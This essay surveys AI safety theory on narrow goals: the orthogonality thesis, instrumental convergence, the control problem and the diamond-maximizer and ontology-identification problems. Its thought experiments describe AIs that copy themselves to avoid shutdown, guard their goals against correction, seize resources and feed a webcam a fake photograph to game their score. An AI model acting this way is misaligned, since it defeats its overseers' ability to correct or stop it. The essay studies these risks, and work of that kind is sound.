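# Narrow and non-human-centred goals for highly capable AI, and how the choice of goal affects control

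## The question and the ideas it rests on

In AI safety, the *control problem* is how people could keep an AI more capable than themselves from acting against them. Much of the work on it concerns what goals such an AI should have. The obvious choice is to have it share human goals, or at least help people achieve them, but nobody has managed to write down what humans want. People disagree about what matters, change their minds, and care about a great many things. A newcomer might reasonably suggest instead giving the AI a simple goal that has nothing to do with human values, such as making diamonds or calculating the digits of pi.

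The suggestion combines three questions. Is an AI like that possible, or would a very intelligent machine drop such a silly goal for a better one? If it is possible, would it be easier to control than an AI that aims at human values? And if it did exactly what its makers built it to do, would anyone be happy with the result?

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He called this the *orthogonality thesis*. It implies that an AI whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi is possible in principle. He thought such an AI would probably be easier to build than one with human-like values, but he did not think it would be safe. Being easier to build would not make it easier to control, because it would stop cooperating with humans if it expected to calculate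 more digits by destroying the human species.

Whether an AI's success would be acceptable depends heavily on the goal its designers pick. An AI that succeeded completely at making diamonds would have no reason to leave any people alive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, make a more general argument in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that happy, healthy and free people are hardly ever the most efficient way to achieve anything else, so an AI would keep people that way only if it cared about them at least a little. The argument plainly applies to goals such as making diamonds or calculating pi. It may also apply to the goal of promoting the welfare of all sentient beings, since humans may not be the most efficient way to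 produce welfare either, but some people would consider that outcome good.

### Narrow purpose and narrow ability

A chess engine has *narrow ability*. It plays chess better than any human but can do nothing else. People don't worry that it will take over the world to win more games, because it cannot represent or affect anything outside the board.

A hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make diamonds can do physics, write software, run a company and persuade people. This AI has a *narrow purpose* but general ability. The chess engine is harmless because of what it cannot do, and the diamond-making AI lacks those limits. Bostrom's own examples include an AI whose sole goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. That goal is about as simple as winning at chess, yet an AI with general ability could use satellites, money and new kinds of sensor to pursue it.

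Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. He doesn't include wisdom or good taste in goals. To a reader who does include them, a highly intelligent machine whose only goal is to count grains of sand will seem absurd, but that follows from the reader's definition and doesn't show whether people could build one.

### Goals and expected utility

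A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* describes final goals as the ultimate objectives that agents aim for. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent wants as a means to something else. Bostrom's example is filling out a tax return. Hardly anyone has a deep urge to do this, but people do it because failing to would cause trouble that interferes with nearly everything they do care about. An agent will give up an instrumental goal when it learns of a better way to get what it wants, but such a discovery gives it no reason to give up a final goal.

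Philosophers and economists have a standard way to describe how an agent with a goal should choose when it is unsure what will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sums it up as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". *Utility* here is just a number that scores an outcome by the agent's own goal. For an act *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

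EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

where p(o | a) is the probability of the outcome if the agent does *a*, and u(o) is the outcome's utility. The agent multiplies each outcome's score by its probability and adds up the results.

Suppose a diamond-making AI scores outcomes by tonnes of diamond. It can run an existing press, which will certainly produce 10 tonnes, or build a factory, which has a 50% chance of producing 30 tonnes and a 50% chance of producing nothing. The press has an expected score of 10, and the factory has an expected score of 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15, so the AI builds the factory. An agent that always picks the option with the highest expected score is a *maximizer*.

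If building the factory meant draining the lake that a town drinks from, the factory would still score 15. What happens to the town affects the score only if it changes the number of diamonds.

Real AI systems need not work like this. Today's systems are trained neural networks, which need not contain any formula for utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, treating an AI as a machine that makes decisions, and maybe as one that applies the theory of rational choice, can often help people understand it, but this need not describe how AI systems work. Arguments about maximizers deserve more weight the more closely an AI resembles one.

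### Instrumental convergence

In the factory example, the 50% chance of failure could be the chance that the AI's owners switch it off before it finishes. If the AI could first copy itself onto a second computer, and doing so would remove that risk but reduce output by one tonne, the factory plan would score 29 instead of 15. A maximizer would make the copy, although its goal includes nothing about staying alive. The result would be the same if the AI were counting digits of pi instead of tonnes of diamond.

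Bostrom turned this pattern into a general claim, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five:

- Survival, since an agent that still exists can keep working on its goal.
- Keeping the final goal unchanged. If people rewrite a diamond-maker to want rubies, the world will end up with fewer diamonds.
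- Better reasoning and more information.
- Better technology.
- Resources such as matter, energy and computing power.

The argument may still apply to an AI with a modest goal. Bostrom considers an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use more resources to check and recheck its count. Each check raises the probability of success by less than the one before. But if checking takes away nothing the agent cares about, and no other option scores higher, a maximizer keeps checking and acquiring equipment to check with.

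A 2017 talk by Soares, as published by the Future of Life Institute, gives a more mathematical explanation of why leaving people out of a goal does not protect them. A system that optimizes over *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because doing so can yield a little more of what the objective counts. If one of those remaining variables is the temperature of the atmosphere, the result could be terrible for people even though the AI is not trying to harm them. Bostrom adds that people could threaten such an AI's plans and are made of matter it could use.

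This argument is about what an agent would have reason to do, and Bostrom attaches conditions to it. Without technology that makes resources easy to acquire, an agent might use up more than it gains by seizing them. An agent among rivals of similar power might find that others have already taken the available resources. Some agents would have reason to change their own final goals, for instance to make a promise that others can trust. Bostrom also warns that an agent's specific actions can't be predicted from its likely instrumental goals alone. So the thesis does not show that every AI with a narrow purpose would try to seize resources, but anyone who thinks an AI whose purpose doesn't involve humans would leave them alone needs to give an argument for that.

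### Control, specification and instilling

Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a narrow and a wide sense of "control problem". The narrow problem is how humans can remain in control of an AI once it is superintelligent. The wide problem is how to make sure that the AI turns out to be good by human standards, which people often call *value alignment*. Solving one does not necessarily solve the other. A company that could reliably switch off its diamond-making AI would have solved the narrow problem, even if the AI cared about no one. If an AI were kind to everybody but nobody could stop it, only the wide problem would be solved.

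Someone choosing a goal for an AI wants assurance that the AI will not act against its makers. That assurance could come from the goal itself or from limits on what the AI can do. Proposals to give the AI a simple goal take the first approach. If the instrumental convergence thesis is right, a simple goal does little by itself to provide the assurance, and the makers would still need the off switch to work.

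Designers also have two separate jobs in giving an AI a goal. One is *specification*, which means stating the goal so that whatever satisfies the statement is what they meant. Müller mentions King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. He got exactly what he asked for, so the fault was in the wish.

*Instilling* a goal means getting a trained AI to pursue the stated goal and to keep pursuing it as it becomes more capable. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives two early examples of how this could fail. In one, users press a reward button whenever an AI pleases them, and the designers hope that it will come to care about pleasing people. The AI may instead come to care about the reward total and fill the solar system with ever larger records of that number. In the other, an AI that trains on making humans smile ends up with a goal that tiny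 smiley faces would satisfy. These thought experiments predate modern machine learning. They show how an acquired goal could differ from the intended one, but not how often it would.

A simple goal mostly helps with specification. Someone with a flawless written definition of diamond would still have to make an AI pursue diamond rather than a reading on the instrument that detects it. Bostrom says in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, and doesn't imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligent agent a goal of their choosing. A simple goal would probably be *easier* to build in, as he remarks, but doing so could still be very hard.

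### The targets under discussion

A *target* is the goal or set of values that designers try to give an AI, whether or not they succeed. A *human-centred* target depends on what humans value, want or need. Designers could state a *non-human-centred* target without mentioning human values or wishes. The table lists the targets that come up most often in this debate.

| Target | Does it refer to humans? | How long does a statement of it seem to be? |
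|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | No | A few sentences of physics and chemistry |
| One bounded task, such as painting one car pink | The task need not, but the limits on side effects usually do | One sentence for the task, and much more for what must not happen along the way |
| Truth | No | One word, until someone has to say how to measure it |
| The welfare of all sentient beings | As some beings among many, without reference to their wishes | One sentence, with "welfare" and "sentient" left open |
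| Human values | Yes | One sentence if it points to human minds, and no known end if it lists what is in them |
| Obedience to instructions | Yes, to the people who give them | One sentence, with the details arriving later in each instruction |

The goal of making diamonds has the most exact definition. *Diamond maximizer*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, scores a history of the universe by how many carbon atoms are covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and for how long. Truth is a less simple goal than it sounds, because a list of random correct arithmetic equations would satisfy it, and presumably nobody who proposes truth as a goal wants only that.

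The bounded task is harder to classify. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that carries out human orders, such as curing cancer, that are limited in scope and can be completed with limited effort. Specifying a cure that doesn't kill patients or have other side effects would be difficult, though perhaps simpler than specifying everything of value. So even a task that doesn't mention humans tends to involve human concerns, because they determine what the AI should avoid. The article's AI also combines two of the targets in the table, following orders and completing bounded tasks, but an AI could have one without the other. It could want to finish one fixed task and ignore every later instruction, or it could obey an instruction that has no natural end.

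The goal of promoting the welfare of all sentient beings covers more than people. Müller explains that philosophers call a being a *moral patient* if harm to it matters, and that simple animals which feel pain can qualify even though they cannot make justified choices. An AI with this goal would not have to ask what humans want. Its designers would still have to decide which beings are sentient and what is good for them, and it is hard to see how they could do so without human judgement.

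The gap between a goal's statement and what it refers to is widest for human values. Yudkowsky, in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake. The list begins with life, consciousness and activity, followed by health, several kinds of pleasure and happiness, and 25 more items, and Yudkowsky considers it incomplete. His own, much shorter proposal is that the AI should do what existing humans would want if they knew what it knew, could think as fast as it could and understood themselves perfectly, wherever most of them would agree. The proposal is short because it refers to human minds and leaves the AI to work out what is in them.

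The last column of the table is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The definition of diamond can be brief because chemists have worked out what a covalent bond is, but nobody has done the same for welfare. *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (Sotala, 2015) points out that very few concepts can be defined in a brief sentence or by a list of necessary and sufficient criteria. Sotala suggests that if human values were hard only in that ordinary way, there would be little to argue about. The people who worry most about human values make the stronger claim that these pose a difficulty beyond the general one of getting an AI to understand anything.

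## Whether a highly capable AI could have a narrow, non-human purpose

According to the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligent AI could have a purpose as narrow as making diamonds. Many people's first reaction is to doubt this, because they expect a machine that understood physics, economics and philosophy to realise that diamonds aren't worth the trouble and find something better to do. If they are right, attempts to build a superintelligence with a narrow purpose will fail, and nobody needs to fear one. The thesis has several versions, some much easier to defend than others.

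### What the thesis claims

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. The thesis is that an agent could exist at almost every point on the graph. He allows for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

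In *Arguing Orthogonality, published form*, the final text of his *General Purpose Intelligence* paper, Armstrong concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. His counterexamples include an agent that wants to be less efficient and one whose goal would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He therefore defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't unmanageably complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. Making diamonds and calculating pi both meet these conditions.

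Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry written mainly by Yudkowsky, separates a weak form from a strong one. According to the weak form, if it is possible to work out how to achieve a goal, then some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be complicated, inefficient or defective, and that the only difficulty it faces is that of the goal itself. For example, no agent can make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, but this is because the goal is impossible, not because there is any problem with wanting it.

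The entry supports the strong form with a thought experiment. Suppose aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip they made. People would buy wire, build factories, research better factories, and keep themselves fed so they could continue. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same question of how to get more paperclips. If the strong form were false, this agent would have to be worse at making paperclips than an equally well-equipped agent that wanted the money, perhaps because it could only keep its goal by failing to notice how pointless paperclips are.

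Even the strong form is about how well such an agent could think, and it doesn't explain how engineers could give the agent its goal. One suitable design is enough to make it true, so other designs might accept only certain kinds of goal. For example, AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that maximizes a reward signal, would be hard to convert into one that cares about diamonds.

### Two arguments for it

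The older argument comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Applied to AI, it goes like this:

1. Becoming more intelligent gives an agent only truer beliefs and better ways of getting what it wants.
2. Beliefs alone never move an agent to act. It also needs a desire.
3. So becoming more intelligent does not, by itself, give an agent any particular final goal.

A diamond-making AI might know that draining a lake will leave a town without water. On Hume's view, this knowledge will change its plans only if the town's water supply affects something it wants.

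Many philosophers reject the second premise because they think some beliefs, such as the belief that an act is wrong, can motivate a person without a separate desire. Bostrom says his thesis could hold even if they are right. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override whatever such beliefs made it want. It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Or it might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire.

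The suggestion about overriding desires is weaker than it looks. As *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) points out, Bostrom's replies to critics appeal to the possibility of overwhelming and stable final goals. But someone who thinks that enough reflection can dissolve any desire will reject that possibility. Defenders of the thesis need some reason to think that a goal can remain stable as the agent becomes more intelligent.

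The constructive argument tries to give one by describing how to build the agent:

1. A planner can consist of a model that predicts what each plan would lead to, a search that goes through the plans, and a scoring function that ranks the predicted results.
2. The model and the search can do their work whatever the scoring function counts.
3. So replacing the scoring function leaves the planner's predictions and its search as good as before.
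4. So if a planner like this can be highly capable with one goal, it can be equally capable with any other goal that it can score from its predictions.

The planner picks the plan *p* with the highest value of U(M(p)), where M is the model and U is the scoring function. U is applied only to the model's output.

Suppose a planner runs a workshop for three days, starting with one machine. Each day the planner can build another machine, make paperclips (100 per machine) or make bandages (20 per machine), so there are 27 possible plans. The table shows the model's predictions for six of them.

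| Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Paperclips | Bandages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | Paperclips | Paperclips | 300 | 0 |
| Build | Paperclips | Paperclips | 400 | 0 |
| Build | Build | Paperclips | 300 | 0 |
| Build | Paperclips | Bandages | 200 | 40 |
| Build | Bandages | Bandages | 0 | 80 |
| Bandages | Bandages | Bandages | 0 | 60 |

If the scoring function counts paperclips, the planner builds a machine on the first day and makes paperclips for the next two. If a programmer changes one line so that the function counts bandages, the planner makes bandages on those two days instead. It finds the best of all 27 plans in both cases, so the paperclip goal doesn't make it any less intelligent. It also builds a machine first in both cases, which is a very small example of instrumental convergence.

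Arbital argues that changing a mind's goals has different effects from changing its beliefs. This is a reply to the possible objection that the same kind of argument would show intelligence to be independent of arithmetic, since programmers could also build a mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5. In the workshop example, changing the planner's goal does not make it worse at producing either paperclips or bandages. But if the programmer makes the model wrongly predict that extra machines produce nothing, the planner will never build one, and it will end up with 300 paperclips instead of 400, or 60 bandages instead of 80.

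Armstrong extends the argument to superintelligence by imagining an *oracle*, an AI that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. Engineers could connect the oracle to an AI with human-level ability and any goal. This AI would ask the oracle about each option and choose the one that best served its goal, so the two together would act as a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who thinks that superintelligence requires particular goals must therefore claim either that nobody could build an oracle or that its answers would be useful only to an asker with those goals.

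I find this persuasive as far as it goes, but the workshop planner has it easy.

It can check all 27 plans, but a planner in the real world can only ever check a tiny fraction of its possible plans. It has to choose which plans to consider and which consequences to look into. The most serious doubts about the strong form arise from the possibility that these choices depend on the planner's goal.

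### Moral truth and second thoughts

Some philosophers hope that reasoning well leads to moral insight. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) names Derek Parfit and Peter Singer among them. On this view, a mind that reasoned better than humans about everything would also reason better about ethics. It would discover that killing people for diamonds is wrong, and so wouldn't do it.

This objection assumes that there are moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent mind would find them, and that any mind which understood them would act on them. It depends most on the last assumption. Someone could add the sentence "people matter more than paperclips" to the workshop planner's model, and the planner could use it to predict what moral philosophers will say, but its scoring function would still count paperclips. The objector has to explain why a much more intelligent planner couldn't work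 the same way.

One possible explanation is that predicting what people say about morality isn't the same as understanding it, and that real understanding would change what the planner wants. Bostrom replies that real understanding might then require some faculty beyond skill at planning, which a powerful AI could lack. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning.

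*The Domain of Orthogonality* objects that if moral truths motivate by themselves, a large part of Bostrom's graph of intelligence and goals would be empty. That seems right if "intelligence" includes moral understanding. But people who want to control an AI need to know whether a machine could be extremely good at achieving its goals without caring about morality, and Bostrom's reply leaves that possibility open.

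Armstrong adds that if all superintelligent AIs ended up with the same morality, they would have to do so even when their makers tried to prevent it. Criminals who knew about the effect would do everything they could to stop their AI from developing a conscience, and they would have to fail every time. This makes universal convergence hard to believe. He admits that the argument does less to rule out the milder possibility that a superintelligent AI could not have some kinds of goal.

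A related objection doesn't assume any moral truths. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine the argument that superintelligent AI could threaten humanity's existence. Its first premise is that such AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means *general intelligence*, the kind humans have, only more of it, and in the second it means *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal.

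Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the AI should be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do. A person brought up to care only about paperclips might later decide that other things matter too. If both are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that humans would lose control. AlphaGo, for example, is superhuman at the board game Go but knows nothing about the world beyond the board.

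AlphaGo, like a chess engine, has only narrow ability, so its harmlessness doesn't show that a general planner with a narrow purpose would be harmless. The point about reflection is more difficult. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal, and perhaps sometimes would. But it would need a standard to judge whether another goal was better, and the only standard it has is its present goal. A paperclip maximizer would judge a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether it led to more paperclips. Usually it wouldn't, so the AI wouldn't switch.

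Häggström describes an exception. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip the captor can find if it refuses, and promises to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it obeys. The maximizer obeys because that means more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller and colleagues, 2020) allows for such cases by distinguishing the claim that a goal and a level of intelligence can go together in every environment from the weaker claim that they can do so in at least one.

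Häggström argues that if an AI gave up making paperclips because it concluded that ecosystems were worth more, its goal was never just paperclips. It must have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". The logic is good, but it doesn't help a designer much, because an AI that has made paperclips for ten years might have either goal, and its makers couldn't tell which from its output. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* raises a similar objection to the thought experiment itself. It accepts that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values, but not the further assumption that a "dumb target" will survive open-ended reflection. Häggström's argument shows why an agent with a definite final goal would usually protect it, but not that a real AI would have such a goal.

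### Whether goals and intelligence come apart

Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* takes a position between orthogonality and the view that all minds want the same things once they are intelligent enough. Taylor thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents agree. In her view, an agent can't be neatly divided into beliefs that improve with thinking and values that stay the same.

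She starts from the fact that no real agent can work out the expected utility of everything. Agents with limited ability tend to have inconsistent preferences. Someone might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and pay a little for each swap until they had their original drink back and less money. More intelligent agents tend to notice such patterns and get rid of them, so a change in intelligence also changes something that looks like values.

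This counts against the claim that intelligence has no effect on values. But it does little to rule out narrow purposes, since wanting as many paperclips as possible is consistent. Taylor herself rejects the claim that all goals converge, partly because the standard theory of rational choice doesn't specify the utility function.

Taylor also argues that beliefs and values can stand in for each other. Suppose one planner thinks the chance of rain is 1/2 and cares equally about diamonds made in wet and dry weather. Another thinks the chance of rain is 2/3 but counts diamonds made in the rain at half their value. The second planner gives rainy-day diamonds a weight of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 and dry-day diamonds a weight of 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. The weights are equal, as they are for the first planner, so the two will always make the same choices, and an observer could not tell which planner had which beliefs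 and values. Taylor infers that if thinking changes beliefs, it probably changes values too.

She considers this weaker than her argument about limited ability, and it does have a gap. It shows that behaviour doesn't reveal where beliefs end and values begin, but someone who could read the workshop planner's code would still be able to tell them apart.

Taylor's argument about concepts is a stronger challenge to the idea that a highly capable AI could have a narrow purpose. People define paperclips in terms of everyday objects, and a mind that came to understand the world in very different terms would have to decide what counted as a paperclip in those terms. Taylor suspects that paperclips make most sense as a goal for a mind of roughly human intelligence. Her very rough guess is that values are only 3 degrees away from being fixed by intelligence, though she says it isn't clear what that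 number would measure. Wei Dai replied in a comment on her essay that alignment matters as much as ever so long as superintelligent AIs can end up with different values and people could accept only some of them.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and argues from evolution that an intelligence without a rich set of values couldn't function. Living things have to keep repairing and feeding themselves or die, and natural selection has given them preferences that work as shortcuts for this. An animal that spits out a bitter berry because of the taste, for example, doesn't have to eat it to find out whether it is poisonous. Preferences also direct an animal's attention. Without them, Heylighen argues, an intelligence would face the *frame problem*, in which the number of things that might matter grows so fast that no physical computer could go through them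 all. He concludes that nothing could compute a realistic utility function, and that the usual argument that maximizers would seize resources also fails.

He is right that no agent could evaluate everything, and the workshop example hides this. But an agent can need many shortcuts without needing many final goals. Arbital makes the same point about curiosity, arguing that a paperclip maximizer doesn't have to enjoy science to do it, because it can see that science will lead to more paperclips. It could also learn to avoid dead ends and distractions because they waste time. Chess engines can't examine every possible game either, so they use rules of thumb about which positions look promising, and all of those rules serve the single goal of winning.

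Evolution suggests a different problem, however. Natural selection favoured only leaving descendants, but it produced animals that care about sweetness, warmth and company. If training works at all like that, people who select an AI for making diamonds may get one that cares about several things that happened to go along with making diamonds.

### What training can reach

Programmers could give the workshop planner a new purpose by changing one line, but they can't do that with a large neural network because no single line contains its goal. Armstrong acknowledges that many designs lack a separate utility function and suggests other ways to widen the range of goals, such as rewarding an AI for ever more extreme behaviour or threatening one part of a system so that it serves another. He doesn't claim to have proved that people could build an AI with any goal they chose. He says that for designers,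 the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals.

Several objections are strong only as claims about what people can build. Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to large language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from their training text, and take their goals from users' prompts. Even if that is true of today's models, some other kind of AI might want only diamonds. The alignment researcher Alex Turner's claim that agents with a single goal are "anti-natural" also leaves that possibility open. But if every mind that understood morality had to act on it, that would apply to an AI no matter how it was built. Taylor's arguments fall between these two kinds of objection. They count against the strong form of the thesis, and she thinks they cast some doubt on the weak form, but they matter most for predicting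 which minds will actually exist.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in comments on the Arbital entry, gives reasons why some goals might make an agent less efficient. A large AI might contain many internal processes, some of which are good at spreading themselves. An AI with a fixed goal would have to keep suppressing them, while an AI whose goal was to expand its influence could let them spread. It might also be easier to pursue a goal about one's own sensor readings than a goal about the outside world. Yudkowsky had put his confidence in the thesis at 99%. Christiano thought that was too high even for the claim that a paperclip maximizer half as efficient as its best rivals is possible, though he considered that claim "very likely".

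A small loss of efficiency might not matter much. In Christiano's rough model of a race between two AI projects, whose productivity varies randomly by about a factor of two, a project with a 5% handicap still has about a 48% chance of winning, down from 50%. He worried more that people would underestimate such losses, and would argue sloppily that one approach to AI was 10% as effective as another when it was 0.0001% as effective. He thinks that if some goals are impractical for a highly capable AI, human values are much more likely to be among them than making paperclips.

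## The view that even a simple physical goal is hard to give an AI

Even if a highly capable AI could have making diamonds as its only goal, someone would still have to give it that goal. Yudkowsky and Soares, who both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think this is most of the difficulty. In a 2023 post for MIRI, Soares says that most of the alignment problem is about "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", and that deciding what to point it at is the smaller part.

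Replacing human values with diamonds as the AI's goal makes the smaller part of the problem much easier but leaves the larger part unchanged. In a review of other researchers' plans, Soares accepts that some directions are easier to point an AI in because they are simpler to conceive. But this doesn't let anyone predict which way an AI will be pointing once it has become far more capable.

He also considers an AI whose task is to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and do nothing else. He thinks this is harder to build than an AI that makes as much diamond as possible, partly because "strawberry" is a more complicated concept than "diamond", and partly because the strawberry AI has to be corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down. But he says we have "basically no idea" how to build even the diamond AI.

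### The diamond maximizer

The diamond maximizer problem is to describe a program that, on a large enough computer, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Researchers at MIRI chose diamond as the example because it has an exact chemical definition, so if the problem is still hard, the complexity of human values can't be the reason.

Any nucleus with six protons counts as carbon, however many neutrons it has. Written as a formula, the score described earlier for a whole history of the universe, *h*, is

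U(h) = Σ τ(c, h)

where the sum runs over every carbon atom *c* in that history, and τ(c, h) is the time *c* spends bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, measured by a clock travelling with the atom. A one-carat diamond contains about 10<sup>22</sup> carbon atoms, so it adds about 10<sup>22</sup> atom-years for every year it lasts. One carat that lasts ten years is worth as much as ten carats that last one year, so the AI would have reason to guard its diamonds as well as make them.

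The exact definition is supposed to rule out an unpleasant surprise in which the highest-scoring outcome turns out not to be diamond at all. The large computer removes another difficulty. Like the workshop planner with its 27 plans, the AI can check every option and doesn't need shortcuts. Several problems remain:

- The AI can examine and rewrite itself, so its goal has to be reflectively stable, meaning that it survives the process.
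- It can build other AIs, and has to make sure that they want diamonds too.
- Its computer is a physical object. An AI that models itself as standing outside the world might see no harm in dropping an anvil on its own processor.
- Other agents may be able to predict what it will do, which complicates the theory of how it should choose.
- It has to find diamonds in its own model of the world, and keep finding them when the model changes.

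The last of these is *ontology identification*. An agent's "ontology" is the set of things that make up the world in the agent's model. The tutorial *Ontology identification* describes the problem as loading a goal into an advanced agent whose representation of the world will probably change in ways its developers didn't foresee.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* isolates this difficulty by simplifying the task further. It assumes that the AI runs on a computer that nothing in the world can damage and that there are no other agents like it. Even under these assumptions, nobody knows how to write the program.

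### Why AIXI would make pictures

With unlimited computing power available, the natural place to start is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter sets it out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. AIXI receives sense data and a reward signal, and works roughly like this:

1. It treats every computer program that could be producing its sense data and rewards as a hypothesis about the world.
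2. It gives shorter programs more weight. Each extra bit of length halves the weight, so a program that is ten bits shorter than another starts out 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 times as probable.
3. As data comes in, it shifts weight towards the programs that predicted the data well.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the programs by weight.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent earns a higher average reward than AIXI over all computable environments when those with shorter programs count for more, though AIXI doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment. No real computer could run AIXI. Hutter's bounded version, AIXI-tl, considers only programs below a certain length and running time.

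To turn AIXI into a diamond maximizer, a programmer would have to replace "reward" in the fourth step with "amount of diamond". But AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and the programmer knows only what their outputs mean. If AIXI has a webcam, each program's output is a prediction of the bits the webcam will send. The program might contain a model of every atom in the room, but nobody knows the model's format or how to count the diamonds in it.

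In an extreme example from Arbital, the program that predicts best might simulate a universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves and then works on predicting AIXI's next input. To count the diamonds in AIXI's surroundings, the programmer's formula would have to find the civilization, decode its thoughts, look for a concept like "diamond", and rely on the civilization having already counted the diamonds.

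The programmer can only score what AIXI receives through its sensors. Suppose AIXI gets one point for every webcam frame that shows a diamond. If it tries to grow a diamond in front of the webcam, each frame has a 90% chance of showing one. If it seizes control of the webcam and feeds it a photograph of a diamond, the chance is 99%. Over 1,000 frames, the expected scores are 900 and 990, so AIXI uses the photograph. A stricter test of what counts as a convincing picture doesn't help, because two plans that produce the same frames must get the same score.

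In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc notes that scoring an agent's inputs keeps its goal well defined however much it revises its model of the world, since the set of possible inputs never changes. He still finds this approach unsatisfactory, because people who build an agent care about what it does to the world.

Later work has widened the range of goals without removing this limit. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a much larger class of utility functions. Wyeth and Hutter want users to be able to specify the agent's goals, partly because AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards it was given. But their utility functions still score the history of the agent's actions and inputs, so two situations that produce the same history get the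 same score, even if one contains a diamond and the other a photograph of one.

### What happens when the physics is wrong

One way round this is to allow only hypotheses that people can read. Arbital describes an imagined version called AIXI-atomic, which considers only universes made of classical atoms, roughly as physicists pictured them in 1900. Its model lists every atom with a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms. The programmers also supply a rule for predicting webcam data from the simulated light that hits a simulated webcam, so that the AI can compare each universe with what it sees.

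This AI would maximize diamond in a universe made of such atoms, but in ours it would eventually find evidence of nuclear physics. A person who wanted diamonds would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and some electrons around it, and would keep pursuing diamonds. AIXI-atomic can't do that because none of its hypotheses includes protons.

The AI has to explain the evidence using classical atoms alone. The simplest explanation is an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. Under this hypothesis, the carbon in the AI's surroundings is just a pattern in the computer's memory, and the only atoms of type 6 are outside the simulation. The AI would therefore stop valuing diamonds in its surroundings and try to increase the number outside the simulation.

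It isn't obvious what the AI would do next. Suppose it believed that flashing a certain pattern of light had a one-in-a-billion chance of persuading the outer computer's owners to make a tonne of diamond. It would rather flash the light than run a press that produced ten tonnes of diamond here, because its utility function scores those ten tonnes as zero.

Letting the AI believe in quantum physics wouldn't help if its utility function stayed the same. Suppose it thinks there is a 99.9999% chance that the universe is quantum-mechanical. A quantum universe contains no type-6 atoms, so it scores 0 whatever the AI does. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

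EU(a) = 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × (expected diamond in an atomic universe, given *a*)

The first term is zero for every action, so only the second affects which action the AI chooses. The AI behaves exactly as it would if it thought quantum physics was impossible. In effect, it cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon, which don't exist.

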